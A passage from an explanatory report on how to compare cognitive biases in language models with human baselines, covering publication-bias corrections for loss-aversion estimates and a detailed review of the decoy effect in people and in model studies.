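| No correction | 0.46 |
| Straight line, all studies count equally | 0.23 |
| Curve, all studies count equally | 0.45 |
| Straight line, larger studies count more | 0.01 |

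Because every study had equal weight, seven data points with fewer than ten participants each strongly affected the line. Six came from a single dissertation on 198 children, whose results had been split by age and topic. These tiny groups showed no significant effect, which made small studies as a whole look less inflated, flattened the line, and raised the estimate for large studies.

The blog also reports a new meta-analysis, which took only the main test from each published study. The average d was well above 0.5 without correction and 0.04 with the straight-line correction, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.2. The corrected average is consistent with the failure to find the effect in a representative sample of American adults. A model with a d of 0.2 would be less biased than people if the baseline were the 2018 average, but more biased if it were the corrected one.

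The correction can be wrong. In the weighted analysis, a few very large studies strongly influence the line. Smaller studies can also have larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as when researchers use a stronger manipulation because they can test only a few people. Some kinds of ease-of-retrieval experiment might also work even if the average effect is close to zero. The blog highlights three studies in which people rated their memory of an event as worse after recalling many facts about it.

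Corrections for publication bias become less reliable when true effects vary a lot. Replication Index's *Mindful Meta-Analysis* shows this with research on nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice to steer people. It uses a selection model, which estimates how much less likely some kinds of result are to be published and adjusts the average accordingly. The average effect was 0.35 when the model allowed only for missing non-significant results, but fell to 0.07 when it also allowed for missing results in the wrong direction. The data can't show which is right, because researchers may have hidden wrong-direction results or may rarely have obtained any.

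The two versions differ less in the spread of effects than in their average. In the first, 65% of true effects are above 0.2, compared with 40% in the second. Someone testing a model on one particular nudge would learn little from either average.

For ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it, a selection model estimated an average effect of 0.33 and a regression method estimated −0.27. Selection models can also underestimate the average effect. In a simulation where the true average was zero, one estimated −0.21.

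For loss aversion, Brown and colleagues found many large, imprecise estimates and few small, imprecise ones, which usually suggests publication bias. But λ can't fall below zero and has no upper limit, so low values tend to have small standard errors even if nobody has suppressed any results. A straight-line correction would treat this pattern as bias and could lower the average too far. Brown and colleagues instead compared published papers with working papers. Estimates in the working papers were about 0.27 lower, which gives an average of roughly 1.7, but the difference was not statistically significant and there were only 20 working papers. The model with a λ of 1.5 would still be less loss averse than people if the human average were 1.7.

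### Moderators that turned out not to matter

Selective publication affects estimates of moderator effects as well as averages. If a team tests whether age, incentives and time pressure change a bias and reports only the one that did, a later meta-analysis will contain too few null results. Bıçakçı, Heller and Stoeger looked for this problem in 1,786 moderator effects from 89 meta-analyses of science and mathematics education. They estimate that non-significant moderator effects were about 40% as visible in the literature as the results that selection favoured most.

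The same may not be true of research on cognitive biases, but null results in that field can take years to appear. For example, Röseler and colleagues collected the river data for their anchoring experiments in late 2021, and the journal *Meta-Psychology* published the paper in 2025 as a "File-Drawer Report".

Missing null results make moderators look stronger than they are, which can distort a human baseline adjusted by regression. Suppose studies with students give an average d of 0.5, and the general public appears to score 0.3 lower in the published literature. The adjusted baseline is 0.2, and a model with a d of 0.3 counts as more biased than the public. If the true difference is only 0.1, the baseline should be 0.4 and the model is less biased.

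Many meta-analyses also have too few studies to estimate a moderator well. Under the conditions Bıçakçı and colleagues considered typical of their field, detecting an ordinary moderator takes about 14 independent effects in each category. Brown and colleagues had 98 laboratory experiments but only 17 online ones, although teams studying models most often recruit people online.

### Choosing an average that fits the model's task

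A meta-analytic average is a usable human baseline only when it is estimated for study features that match the model's task. For instance, the regression by Brown and colleagues gives an average λ of 1.99 for a reference study, defined as a published laboratory experiment in economics that asks European university students to choose between hypothetical gambles and reports the mean of their individual coefficients. That figure might suit a model tested on similar gambles, but not one tested on a different task.

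Yechiam and Tarabeih asked GPT-4o to accept or reject a series of coin tosses, each with a possible win of $6 and a possible loss that rose from $2 to $10 over the series. Its average loss aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.09, and this rose to 1.79 when the prompt included the abstract by Brown and colleagues. Without the abstract, GPT-4o was far less loss averse than people if the human average is 1.96, but about as loss averse if it is 1.07.

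The second comparison is much closer to the model's task, since the sums were small and the losses were spread evenly around the win. An even closer comparison is with the people in Zeif and Yechiam's second study who could accept or reject each toss, and whose average was 1.00. But the two papers calculate λ differently. Yechiam and Tarabeih divide the win by the largest loss accepted and by the smallest loss refused, then average the results. Someone who accepts a loss of $5 and refuses a loss of $6 gets 1.10 by this method and 1.00 by the method used for the people. The difference in formulas alone could therefore explain the whole gap of 0.09 between GPT-4o and people.

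The remaining mismatch is that GPT-4o saw the losses in rising order and the people saw them in random order. In Zeif and Yechiam's first study, rising order increased the human λ by 0.27, but most of the losses on that list were smaller than the win. That result doesn't show how much order would matter on a balanced list, so the best baseline for GPT-4o would come from giving people the same nine tosses in the same order.

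## When the decoy effect appears in people, vanishes or reverses

The decoy effect, also called the attraction effect or the asymmetric dominance effect, is a rise in how often one option is chosen when another option that is clearly inferior to it is added. Changes in how the options are presented can shrink or even reverse the effect in people. It is therefore even more important here than for loss aversion that the human baseline come from people who did nearly the same task as the model.

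### The original experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among products in six categories, including beers, cars and television sets. Each option had two attributes. The table below shows one such choice, with numbers modelled on their beer example.

| Six-pack | Price | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
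| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target is cheaper and the competitor is higher quality, so a reasonable person could choose either. The decoy costs as much as the target but is lower quality, so nobody has a good reason to choose it. The target dominates the decoy, meaning that it is at least as good on both attributes and better on one. The competitor does not dominate the decoy because it costs more.

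A decoy can break two principles of rational choice. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ratio between the shares of two options to stay the same when a third option joins them. Regularity is a weaker requirement, that adding an option must never raise the share of an option that was already there. If every option in set $A$ is also in the larger set $B$, then for any option $x$ in $A$,

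$$P(x \mid A) \ge P(x \mid B)$$

Huber and colleagues quote the psychologist Duncan Luce, who wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice that experiments had not disconfirmed.

Two weeks after the main test, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues suggest that the difference was small because students repeated their earlier answers. Comparisons between different groups of students gave a much stronger effect. One car had a share of 44% without a decoy and 66% with one. The 3-point effect is an average over all six products and the 22-point effect comes from one car, but a team could cite either number from this paper as the original human effect.

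The paper offers several explanations. In the beer example, the decoy widens the range of quality ratings from 20 points to 30, which may make the competitor's 20-point advantage look smaller. People may also settle on the target because it is easy to compare with the decoy but hard to compare with the competitor. Or they may assume that every option on offer is popular, and take the decoy as a sign that other people like products of the target's type. *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect* (Mishra, Umesh and Stem, 1993) found support for the popularity explanation. It also found that seven variables accounted for much of the effect's size, including how well people knew the product, how involved they were in the task and how similar the decoy seemed to the target.

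### Relative and absolute shares

Suppose people split evenly between the target and the competitor. When a decoy is added, 50% choose the target, 35% the competitor and 15% the decoy. The target's absolute share is still 50%, but its relative share, which leaves out the people who chose the decoy, has risen from 50% to 50/85, or 59%. This result violates independence of irrelevant alternatives but not regularity, and a paper could report it as a decoy effect of nine points using the relative share or zero using the absolute share.

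Careless answers affect the target's absolute and relative shares differently. Suppose 30% of people choose at random, and the rest split evenly between the target and the competitor whether or not the decoy is present. When the decoy is present, it gets a third of the random answers, so the target and the competitor get 45% each. The target's absolute share falls from 50% to 45%, while its relative share stays at 50%. In a careless sample, a real decoy effect has to make up for this drop before the absolute share can rise.

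Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) had this problem in *The Limits of Attraction* when they asked about 2,000 web users to choose a television from a list of prices and numerical picture ratings. The users had to answer before they could read a web page, and 16% of those who saw the decoy chose it. The same answers give three different results for the target.

| Measure | Without decoy | With decoy | Change |
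|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute share | 29% | 28% | −1 point |
| Relative share | 29% | 33% | +4 points |
| Relative share, random answers removed | 10% | 23% | +13 points |

For the last row, Frederick and colleagues assumed that everyone who chose the decoy was answering at random, and that the other options received random answers at a matching rate. They then subtracted those answers, which raises the effect size from a d of about 0.1 to about 0.6 on the logistic conversion. The assumption is plausible for people in a hurry to read something else, but the decoy television was $11 cheaper than the target, so some people may have chosen it to get the cheapest set.

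#### Experiments with two decoys

Many recent experiments have no group that chooses without a decoy. Instead, people choose from two sets that both contain options A and B, one with a decoy that should help A and the other with a decoy that should help B. The option that the decoy should help is called the target. The researchers calculate the target's share of the choices that went to A or B in each set, then average the two shares. If the decoys have no effect, the average is 50% even when people strongly prefer A. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, the target's share is 80% in the first set and 20% in the second.

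In *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) show that a common way of calculating this average is biased. Many papers add up the choices from both sets before dividing. Suppose a person chooses the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times in set 1, and the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times in set 2. The target's shares are 60% and 40%, which average to 50%, so there is no effect. Adding up the choices first gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, because set 1 counts twice as much as set 2, where the person chose the third option more often.

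Averaging the two shares with equal weight removes the bias. When Katsimpokis and colleagues did this for five published studies, the 95% intervals led to the same conclusion about the decoy effect as before for each study. The correction made little difference because so few people choose a dominated decoy that the two sets usually have similar totals. It mattered more for other effects, where the third option is attractive.

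Switching to absolute shares made a bigger difference. If regularity holds, A's share in set 1 can't exceed its share when people choose between A and B alone, and neither can B's in set 2. Those two-option shares add up to 100%, so the target's average absolute share over the two sets can't exceed 50%. An average below 50% doesn't prove that regularity holds, since a larger fall in one option's share can offset a rise in the other's. Katsimpokis and colleagues applied this test to four of the studies. The effect was weaker than the original papers had reported, and in one study, where people judged the size of rectangles, it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

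The meaning of a raw shift also depends on the study design. If each decoy raises its target's relative share by 10 points, the average target share is 60%, or 10 points above an even split, but A's share differs by 20 points between the two sets. A human baseline based on the difference between sets could therefore be twice as large as one based on the average target share, even if the decoys had the same effect on people.

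### Numbers, photographs and tasted drinks

Frederick and colleagues suspected that the effect depended on describing every attribute with a number. They ran 19 experiments in which people learned about at least one attribute without numbers, for example by seeing or tasting it. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a soft drink, and some also tasted a diluted grape version. The diluted drink should have raised the share choosing full-strength grape, but that share fell from 53% to 39%. None of the 19 experiments showed a significant rise in the target's share, and one, on bottled water, showed a significant fall, from 70% to 52%.

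Many of these experiments were too small to detect a moderate effect, but together they had more than 4,600 responses. On average, weighted by sample size, the target's absolute share fell by about five percentage points and its relative share by one or two. These figures are hard to reconcile with an average rise of even a few points.

Other experiments kept the product the same and changed only the format. In one, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516 (the target). When the text gave the probabilities as numbers, adding a decoy with a 23% chance of winning $507 raised the target's share from 14% to 28%. When a shaded wheel showed the probabilities, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. In a smaller experiment on televisions, the decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when a number described the picture quality, but lowered it from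 53% to 35% when people saw sample photographs.

Across their studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant decoy effect in four of five tests that used only numbers and in two of five that combined numbers with pictures or verbal descriptions. They found none in 27 tests where people could directly experience at least one attribute. They also failed to reproduce a classroom demonstration from Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational*, in which a decoy had raised the target's share from 32% to 84%.

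Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect, using 23 classes of product, and got 11 reliable effects. In one task, described by Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite, with lesser-known soft drinks as decoys. Eleven successes is a poor record, but if decoys never worked, only about two of the 91 tests would reach the usual threshold for significance in the predicted direction by chance.

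In 2021, Trendl, Stewart and Mullett published another failure to find the decoy effect. They asked people to choose among films by title, and the effect was almost exactly zero, according to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025).

### Were these fair tests?

In their 2014 reply to the two critical papers, Huber, Payne and Puto wrote that the effect can weaken when people already strongly prefer the target or the competitor, fail to notice that the target dominates the decoy, differ in how much weight they give each attribute, or strongly like or dislike the decoy itself. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson suggested in his own reply that a bad decoy may taint the target, as a mouldy orange might put people off all oranges.

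These conditions are sensible, and some of the failed tests did not meet them. In one of the 19 experiments by Frederick and colleagues, the target was a branded orange juice at $3.95 and the decoy was a shop's own-brand juice at $3.75. Because the decoy was cheaper, the target did not strictly dominate it, and 13% of people chose the decoy.

But the conditions don't explain the results for gambles. In the two experiments that compared wheels with numbers, only one of 324 people who saw wheels and a decoy chose the decoy. When another group estimated the probabilities from such wheels, their average estimates were within two points of the true values. People could evidently see that the decoy was worse, yet it had no effect. In the numerical version, the effect appeared despite a strong prior preference, with only 14% of people choosing the target when there was no decoy. The film study by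 Trendl and colleagues met all the conditions on the list, according to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*.

Even if the defenders are right about what makes a fair test, studies that meet every condition measure how strongly decoys affect people in circumstances that favour the effect. A baseline from those studies is likely to be too high for ordinary shopping, where people often have firm preferences and may not notice that one product dominates another.

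### Attributes that people see as amounts

Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, have a more specific explanation for some of the failures. People perceive some visual attributes, such as a bottle's size, as amounts, but colours and shapes can differ without one being more than another. Brendl and colleagues predicted that decoys would work with pictures of amounts, since a smaller amount next to the target could make the target look larger or better.

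In their first experiment, about 1,450 people chose between photographs of two full bottles of olive oil, one big and expensive, the other small and cheap. Adding a partly filled big bottle raised the full big bottle's share from 42.5% to 69.9%, and adding a partly filled small bottle raised the full small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. Measured against people who saw no decoy, the effect is therefore 27 points for the big bottle and 23 for the small one. Comparing the two decoy groups with each other gives 50 points, because the full big bottle's share was 69.9% with the big decoy and 19.9% with the small one.

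The effect reversed when the attributes were not amounts. About 2,000 people chose between two logos that differed only in typeface. Adding a decoy with the target's typeface but uneven letter spacing lowered the target's share from 55% to 46%. In an experiment with arrow-shaped signs, a decoy with a distorted arrow lowered the target's share from 40% to 32%. Almost nobody chose either decoy, so people saw them as inferior. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people may group the decoy with the target and count the decoy's flaw against both.

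Brendl and colleagues also ran an experiment with scarves, and afterwards asked people to choose between the target and the decoy alone. Of 1,496 participants, 577 preferred the supposed decoy and another 100 could not decide. They reasonably excluded both groups, since a test of the decoy effect needs people who regard the decoy as inferior. The result therefore describes only about half of the participants.

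The olive oil results show that the effect doesn't require numbers. They are harder to reconcile with the finding by Frederick and colleagues that decoys do nothing when a wheel shows the probability of winning, because the shaded part of a wheel is also an amount. The closest experiment by Brendl and colleagues used pictures of pool tables, where the white part of the surface determined both the chance of winning and the prize. The big table's share was 42% with its own decoy and 32% with its rival's, a difference of 11 points before rounding. That corresponds to only five or six points when a decoy is compared with no decoy. In the larger wheel experiment, the target's relative share rose by one point (95% confidence interval about −9 to +10), so that experiment could easily have missed an effect of this size.

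Findings on picture quality still conflict. Brendl and colleagues found a strong decoy effect when they showed people photographic prints that differed in size and sharpness. In the television experiment, where people saw photographs of different quality next to numerical prices, the target's share fell. The effect remained when Brendl and colleagues put price tags on the olive oil bottles, so mixing pictures with numbers may not explain the difference.

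### Rectangles, stars and reversals

Some researchers study decoys with tasks that have a correct answer, such as picking the largest of three rectangles. The target and the competitor have the same area, but one is wide and the other tall. The decoy is a slightly smaller version of the target. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021) report in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* that people show the usual effect when the rectangles are in a row and a reversed effect when they form a triangle.

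Spektor and colleagues also point to how long people take to choose. Across eight experiments, most of them already published, very fast choices showed a reversed decoy effect, while slower choices showed the usual one. The average effect in a sample therefore depends partly on how many people choose very quickly.

The evidence for the reversal in triangular arrangements has since weakened. Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed one of the triangle experiments using absolute shares and found no reversal. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* reports a new experiment with rectangles arranged in a triangle, in which the target's average relative share was 50.0% among the 68 people analysed.

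#### Does the competitor also beat the decoy?

The same 2025 paper proposes an explanation for such null results. A decoy is supposed to be worse than the target but not worse than the competitor. Suppose the target and the competitor each have an area of 50 square units and the decoy has an area of 40. Someone who compares widths and heights separately will find that the decoy is larger than the competitor on one of them. But someone who judges total area, as the task requires, will find that the decoy is smaller than both, so it gives the target no advantage over the competitor.

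To test this, the researchers made star-like shapes and asked people which one would need the least extra sand to become a perfect square. They first showed the shapes in pairs. People were 18 percentage points better at rejecting the decoy when it appeared with the target than with the competitor. For rectangles, the difference was only 8.5 points. In a later experiment with three stars arranged in a triangle, the target's relative share was 53.7%, a small but clear decoy effect.

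This idea also explains some results with everyday products. In the fruit experiments by Frederick and colleagues, the decoys were a mouldy orange and a bruised apple. Most people who slightly prefer oranges to apples would still take a fresh apple over a mouldy orange, so the competitor, the fresh apple, beats this decoy almost as easily as the target, the fresh orange, does. Neither decoy changed the target's share by more than about a percentage point.

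The explanation works less well for the logos. Someone who mildly prefers the target's typeface would probably still choose the competitor over a logo with a visible flaw, so the decoy should have had no effect, but it lowered the target's share by nine points. Unequal dominance can explain why the effect sometimes vanishes but not why it reverses. It also doesn't fully explain the results for the rectangles, which produced some inequality when shown in pairs but no decoy effect when arranged in a triangle. The 2025 paper attributes this to layout, because people found rectangles easier to compare side by side than at an angle.

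### A large test with numbers and bar graphs

Hasan and colleagues tested several of these influences at once in a registered report, for which a journal accepts the study's plan before anyone collects the data. They recruited 2,293 Americans on MTurk through CloudResearch. About 2,000 of them each answered 12 questions that offered a target, a competitor and a decoy, and the rest saw no decoys. The questions covered six products, with ratings shown as numbers or as bar graphs. The researchers also varied whether each option had its own row or its own column, and used all six orders of the three options.

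The target's relative share was significantly above 50% in 23 of the 24 combinations of format, layout and order, and the average was about 60%. The effect was weaker with bar graphs than with numbers, and weakest when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. Overall, the effect was about the same with rows as with columns, although several earlier experiments reviewed by Spektor and colleagues had found it mainly when each option had its own row.

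The choice of products also mattered. Hasan and colleagues took highlighters and paper towels from an earlier study because both had produced strong effects there, with the target's relative share at 80% or more. With these two products, the effect was significant in 20 of the 24 combinations. With three products that had new ratings (apartments, cars and laptops), it was significant in 11. Researchers who borrow well-known decoy questions make a similar selection, and may find a larger effect in people than they would with newly written questions.

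These results use relative shares, but the average effect probably violates regularity as well. In earlier studies, 5% to 10% of choices went to the decoy. At that rate, a relative share of 60% means an absolute share of 54% to 57%, still above the 50% limit. In the weakest combination, the relative share was 54.4%, so the absolute share could be above or below the limit.

Hasan and colleagues did not test photographs of products or products that people could handle or taste, so their result fits with the failures Frederick and colleagues reported for such products. But it does rule out the view that the effect is fragile even when people choose from simple ratings.

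### How large the human effect is

In a meta-analysis, *Where are the context effects?*, Cai and Pleskac (2023) combined 23 papers with 29,538 observations on the decoy effect and two related effects. They found that the decoy effect was robust for relative shares but weak for absolute shares. Their conference abstract gives no average effect size, so it can't provide a baseline. They also report that nearly all the studies used one specific arrangement of the options' attributes, so even a precise average would apply mainly to choices built that way.

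The size of the decoy effect varies widely between experiments. The table shows the target's relative share without and with a decoy. This share excludes people who chose the decoy.

| Choice | How people learned about the options | Without decoy | With decoy | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olive oil, big bottle (Brendl and colleagues) | photographs of amounts | 42% | 70% | +27 |
| Televisions (Frederick and colleagues) | numbers | 33% | 58% | +24 |
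| Car A (Huber and colleagues) | numbers | 44% | 66% | +22 |
| Gambles for about $200 or $500 (Frederick and colleagues) | numbers | 14% | 28% | +14 |
| Gambles for $12 or $33 (Frederick and colleagues) | wheels and prizes | 34% | 35% | +1 |
| Arrow signs (Brendl and colleagues) | pictures of shapes and colours | 40% | 32% | −9 |
| Grape Kool-Aid (Frederick and colleagues) | tasting | 53% | 41% | −12 |
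| Televisions (Frederick and colleagues) | photographs and prices | 53% | 36% | −18 |

The shifts for the Kool-Aid and both television experiments come from small samples and are imprecise. The direction of the effect is still dependable when people choose from a table of numbers in which the target clearly dominates the decoy, but its size varies. The shifts in the three numerical rows range from 14 to 24 points. The average relative share of 60% in the registered report corresponds to a shift of about 10 points compared with having no decoy, while the shares of 80% or more for highlighters and paper towels in the earlier study correspond to about 30 points.

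A language model that shifted by 15 points on a table of ratings would therefore be more biased than people on some numerical tasks and less biased on others.

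## The decoy effect in language models

Most decoy tests for language models describe each option in a short text with numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. People show the effect most reliably in that format. But few of the tests include people, so a claim that a model is more biased than people usually depends on human results from a different task. The claim also depends on how a study treats choices of the decoy itself, which people make more often than an accurate model does.

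### When people choose the decoy and the model doesn't

In the earlier example, people split evenly between two options, but after a decoy was added, 50% chose the target, 35% the competitor and 15% the decoy. A model might also split evenly at first, then choose the target 58% of the time, the competitor 42% of the time and never the decoy.

| Measure of the decoy effect | People | Model | Verdict |
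|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in target's absolute share | 0 | +8.0 | model more biased |
| Rise in target's relative share | +8.8 | +8.0 | model slightly less biased |
| Fall in competitor's share | 15.0 | 8.0 | model less biased |
| Rise in relative share, random answers removed | +13.6 | +8.0 | model much less biased |

The last row uses the correction that Frederick and colleagues applied to their television data. If the 15% who chose the decoy were answering at random, then another 15% chose the target at random and 15% chose the competitor at random. Subtracting these random answers leaves 35% of all participants who chose the target while paying attention and 20% who chose the competitor.

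The first two rows differ because

$$\text{absolute share} = (1 - \delta) \times \text{relative share}$$

where δ is the share that chooses the decoy. For the model δ is zero and the two measures agree. For people, the 15% who chose the decoy cancel the whole rise. The absolute share is the right measure for testing regularity. But it is a poor way to compare how strongly a decoy pulls people and models towards the target, because a model that never picks an inferior option gets a higher score just for being careful.

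The choice of measure matters with real data too. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the British behavioural research organisation BIT, describes an experiment in which 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online subscription for $125. Half also saw the decoy, a print-only subscription for $125. The prices come from the classroom demonstration in *Predictably Irrational*.

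The decoy did not raise the target's share among people who had no AI advice, but the share choosing the cheap subscription, which BIT used as its measure, fell by 9.9 points from about 78%. If the target's share stayed at 22%, about 10% of people took the decoy, and the target's relative share rose only from 22% to about 25%. Careless answers could explain half of the fall, because if everyone who took the decoy was answering at random, the cheap option would lose about five points even with no decoy effect. If a model's target share rose by 20 points on this question, the model would be far less biased than the people in that classroom, where the share rose by 52 points, but far more biased than BIT's participants.

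BIT was mainly interested in how people choose when they get advice from a model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among participants who saw the advice by default, the decoy reduced the cheap option's share by about 30 percentage points, three times as much as without AI. In BIT's own trials, Gemini could point out that the print-only offer pushes people towards the dearer subscription and then recommend that subscription anyway, because it compared so well with the print-only offer. The size of the increase is uncertain because 30% of this group dropped out, compared with 6% of those without AI. BIT calculates that in the worst case the dropouts could account for much of the result or even reverse it.

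### Early tests on products

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked in *Instructed to Bias* whether instruction tuning, which trains a model further on examples of instructions and good responses, makes the model more biased. They wrote 432 prompts with two options and 5,184 with a decoy added, covering frying pans, phones, cars and homes. Their score is the target's absolute share with the decoy minus its share without it.

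| Model | Training | Expensive target | Cheap target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | base | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | tuned | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | tuned | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| T5 | base | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | tuned | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral | base | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | tuned | +0.24 | −0.03 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies biases. Their results support this well for two biases, one in choosing between gambles and the other in judging logical arguments. Their results for the decoy effect are much less clear, since only three of the eight scores for tuned models are positive.

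The measure itself probably produced some of the negative scores. DaVinci nearly always picked the last option on the list. The prompts used every order of the options, so a model that always picks the last one picks the target in half of the two-option prompts and a third of the three-option prompts. The difference is −0.17, almost exactly what DaVinci scored, but a measure based on relative shares would give zero. Part of the apparent rise in bias from DaVinci to its tuned successors may therefore be due only to the successors no longer favoring the last option.

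Flan-T5's score of −0.18 has a different cause. Without a decoy, it chose the expensive target almost every time, so adding one could hardly raise the target's share. When the decoy was even more expensive, Flan-T5 sometimes chose it instead. If the target lost choices only to the decoy, the target's relative share stayed near 100% and the decoy did not affect the choice between the target and the competitor.

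Given one unrelated example to show the answer format, GPT-4 scored 0.38 when the target was expensive and 0.05 when it was cheap. Itzhak and colleagues had no human scores for comparison. If the human baseline is the 22-point rise for one car in the original 1982 experiment, GPT-4 was more biased than people when the target was expensive, less biased when it was cheap, and about equally biased on average. To settle the matter, researchers would have to give people a sample of the same prompts and report results for cheap and expensive targets separately.

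### Job candidates

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. In one prompt, a hospital needs a nurse, and clinical decision-making and patient care matter equally. The target candidate has three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, the competitor has six and three, and the decoy has two and five. Such decoys could arise in practice if a database keeps an applicant's old CV alongside the new one, or if applicants learn to submit a second, weaker CV under another name.

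Both models were sensitive to the order of the candidates, so Valkanova and Yordanov used all six orders. They collected 600 answers from GPT-4 per condition and took GPT-3.5's choice probabilities directly from the model. The decoy raised the target's absolute share in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4, though the average effect was larger with GPT-4. GPT-4's exception was the mechanical engineer, one of the jobs that described a qualification by degree instead of years. GPT-4 showed the effect for that job too when the decoy had the same degree as the target.

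Valkanova and Yordanov then gave the decoy every possible combination of qualifications. A decoy generally helped whichever candidate dominated it, and had little influence when both candidates did. With years of experience, the effect was strongest when the target beat the decoy on both qualifications, while with degrees it was strongest when the target and the decoy had the same degree. The size of a model's decoy effect therefore depends on which qualifications the experimenter gives the decoy, as it does for people, so a comparison between models and people is fair only if both face the same decoys.

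Gender, which should not matter, also changed the effect in GPT-3.5. The decoy helped the target only when the two were of the same gender. GPT-4 showed no such pattern on average. A warning that explained the decoy effect and gave an example did not reliably reduce the bias in either model. In GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the bias for some jobs and slightly increased it for others.

The study included no people. Its conclusion that the models are influenced "similarly to human recruiters" relies on older experiments, such as one from 1996 in which participants chose among three candidates based on interview behaviour and past work. Those experiments are enough to support a claim that decoys shift the choices of models and people in the same direction. To show that GPT-4 was more biased than recruiters at this task, the study would have needed recruiters to read the same two-line descriptions.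 A claim about real hiring would need both the recruiters and the model to read full CVs, and Valkanova and Yordanov accept that their simplified task may not generalise to real hiring.

*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) mapped decoy effects in several GPT models. It tested for attraction and for repulsion, in which the decoy hurts the target. It also tested for a similarity effect, in which a new option takes share from options like it, and a compromise effect, in which an option gains by lying between two others. The models showed all four, although their maps differed in some ways from human ones. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it supports the claim that models share these effects with people, but not a claim that theirs are larger or smaller. The models also remained sensitive to context when asked for suggestions or for pros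 and cons, which fits what BIT saw in Gemini's advice.

### Credibility ratings with a human sample

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, had 617 Prolific participants and nine models rate the credibility of information about COVID-19 from 1 to 5, to test whether a less credible decoy page raised the rating of another page. They conclude that the decoy effect is more widespread in models than in people. The human sessions showed no effect overall, though it appeared in some subgroups.

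This comparison is better than most, but the tasks differed slightly because people could skip the decoy page, whereas the models always received it. Participants who never opened the page would pull the average human effect towards zero, as inattentive panel members do. A fair comparison would either require people to read the decoy or give the models the option to skip it.

An effect can also be "more widespread" without being larger, because the phrase refers to how many conditions show a detectable effect. Repeated answers from one model usually vary less than answers from different people, which makes an effect of the same size easier to detect in the model. Suppose a decoy raises ratings by 0.2 points in both people and a model, with 45 answers per condition. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is about 0.21 and the effect is not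 statistically significant. If the model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.06 and the effect is highly significant.

The result for models is not very stable either. The effect mostly disappeared when Liu and He used a single-query version of the test instead of the multi-query version. The published averages for the target are also identical for Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, which looks like a copying error. Because the test measures ratings rather than choices, its results can't be compared directly with a human baseline in percentage points of market share.

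### People who read a table and people who see the product

Suppose adding a decoy raises a model's target share by 15 points when the model reads a table of prices and ratings. People who read such tables have shifted by about 10 to 30 points, so the model is within the human range. People who tasted drinks or looked at photographs of television pictures shifted slightly or in the opposite direction, so the model would be far more biased than they were. But this second comparison mixes a difference between models and people with a difference between formats, because the model only read about its options.

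The mismatch is less certain for hiring. Valkanova and Yordanov cite a 1999 experiment in which people watched candidates on video, without numbers, and still showed the decoy effect. So a text result might carry over to some real decisions, but researchers would have to test that in people for each kind of decision.

Now that some models accept images, researchers can test people and models in the same format. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna choose products from pictures of shop shelves. The study included no decoys, but its results suggest that format matters for models too. Agreement between the models' product preferences on photographed shelves and in a text list was only 0.56 to 0.60, where 1 would be perfect. In the same study, the label A raised a product's odds of being chosen by up to 8.8 times, and the models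 favoured the top of the image much more than people do. Adding a decoy to a picture can change the labels and positions of the other products, so an experimenter would have to rotate both.

Most of the decoy tests used models that are now old, including GPT-4o mini, in which *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios* (Goel, 2026) reports the effect. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), which gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard and a premium product. The prompts varied the context, for instance by presenting the purchase as a treat or as routine. Every model chose the premium product more often in the indulgent contexts, on average more than twice as often. Published research finds a shift in the same direction in people. Neither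 larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the shift. Given these results, it would be rash to assume that newer models ignore decoys.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the models weighed price and quality as people are thought to. An indulgent context should make a buyer care less about price and more about quality. Both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and context they could analyse. A model's choices can therefore shift in the same direction as people's even when it doesn't weigh price and quality as people are thought to, so a match found with tables of numbers may not hold with photographs or full CVs.

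### What a study can show without people

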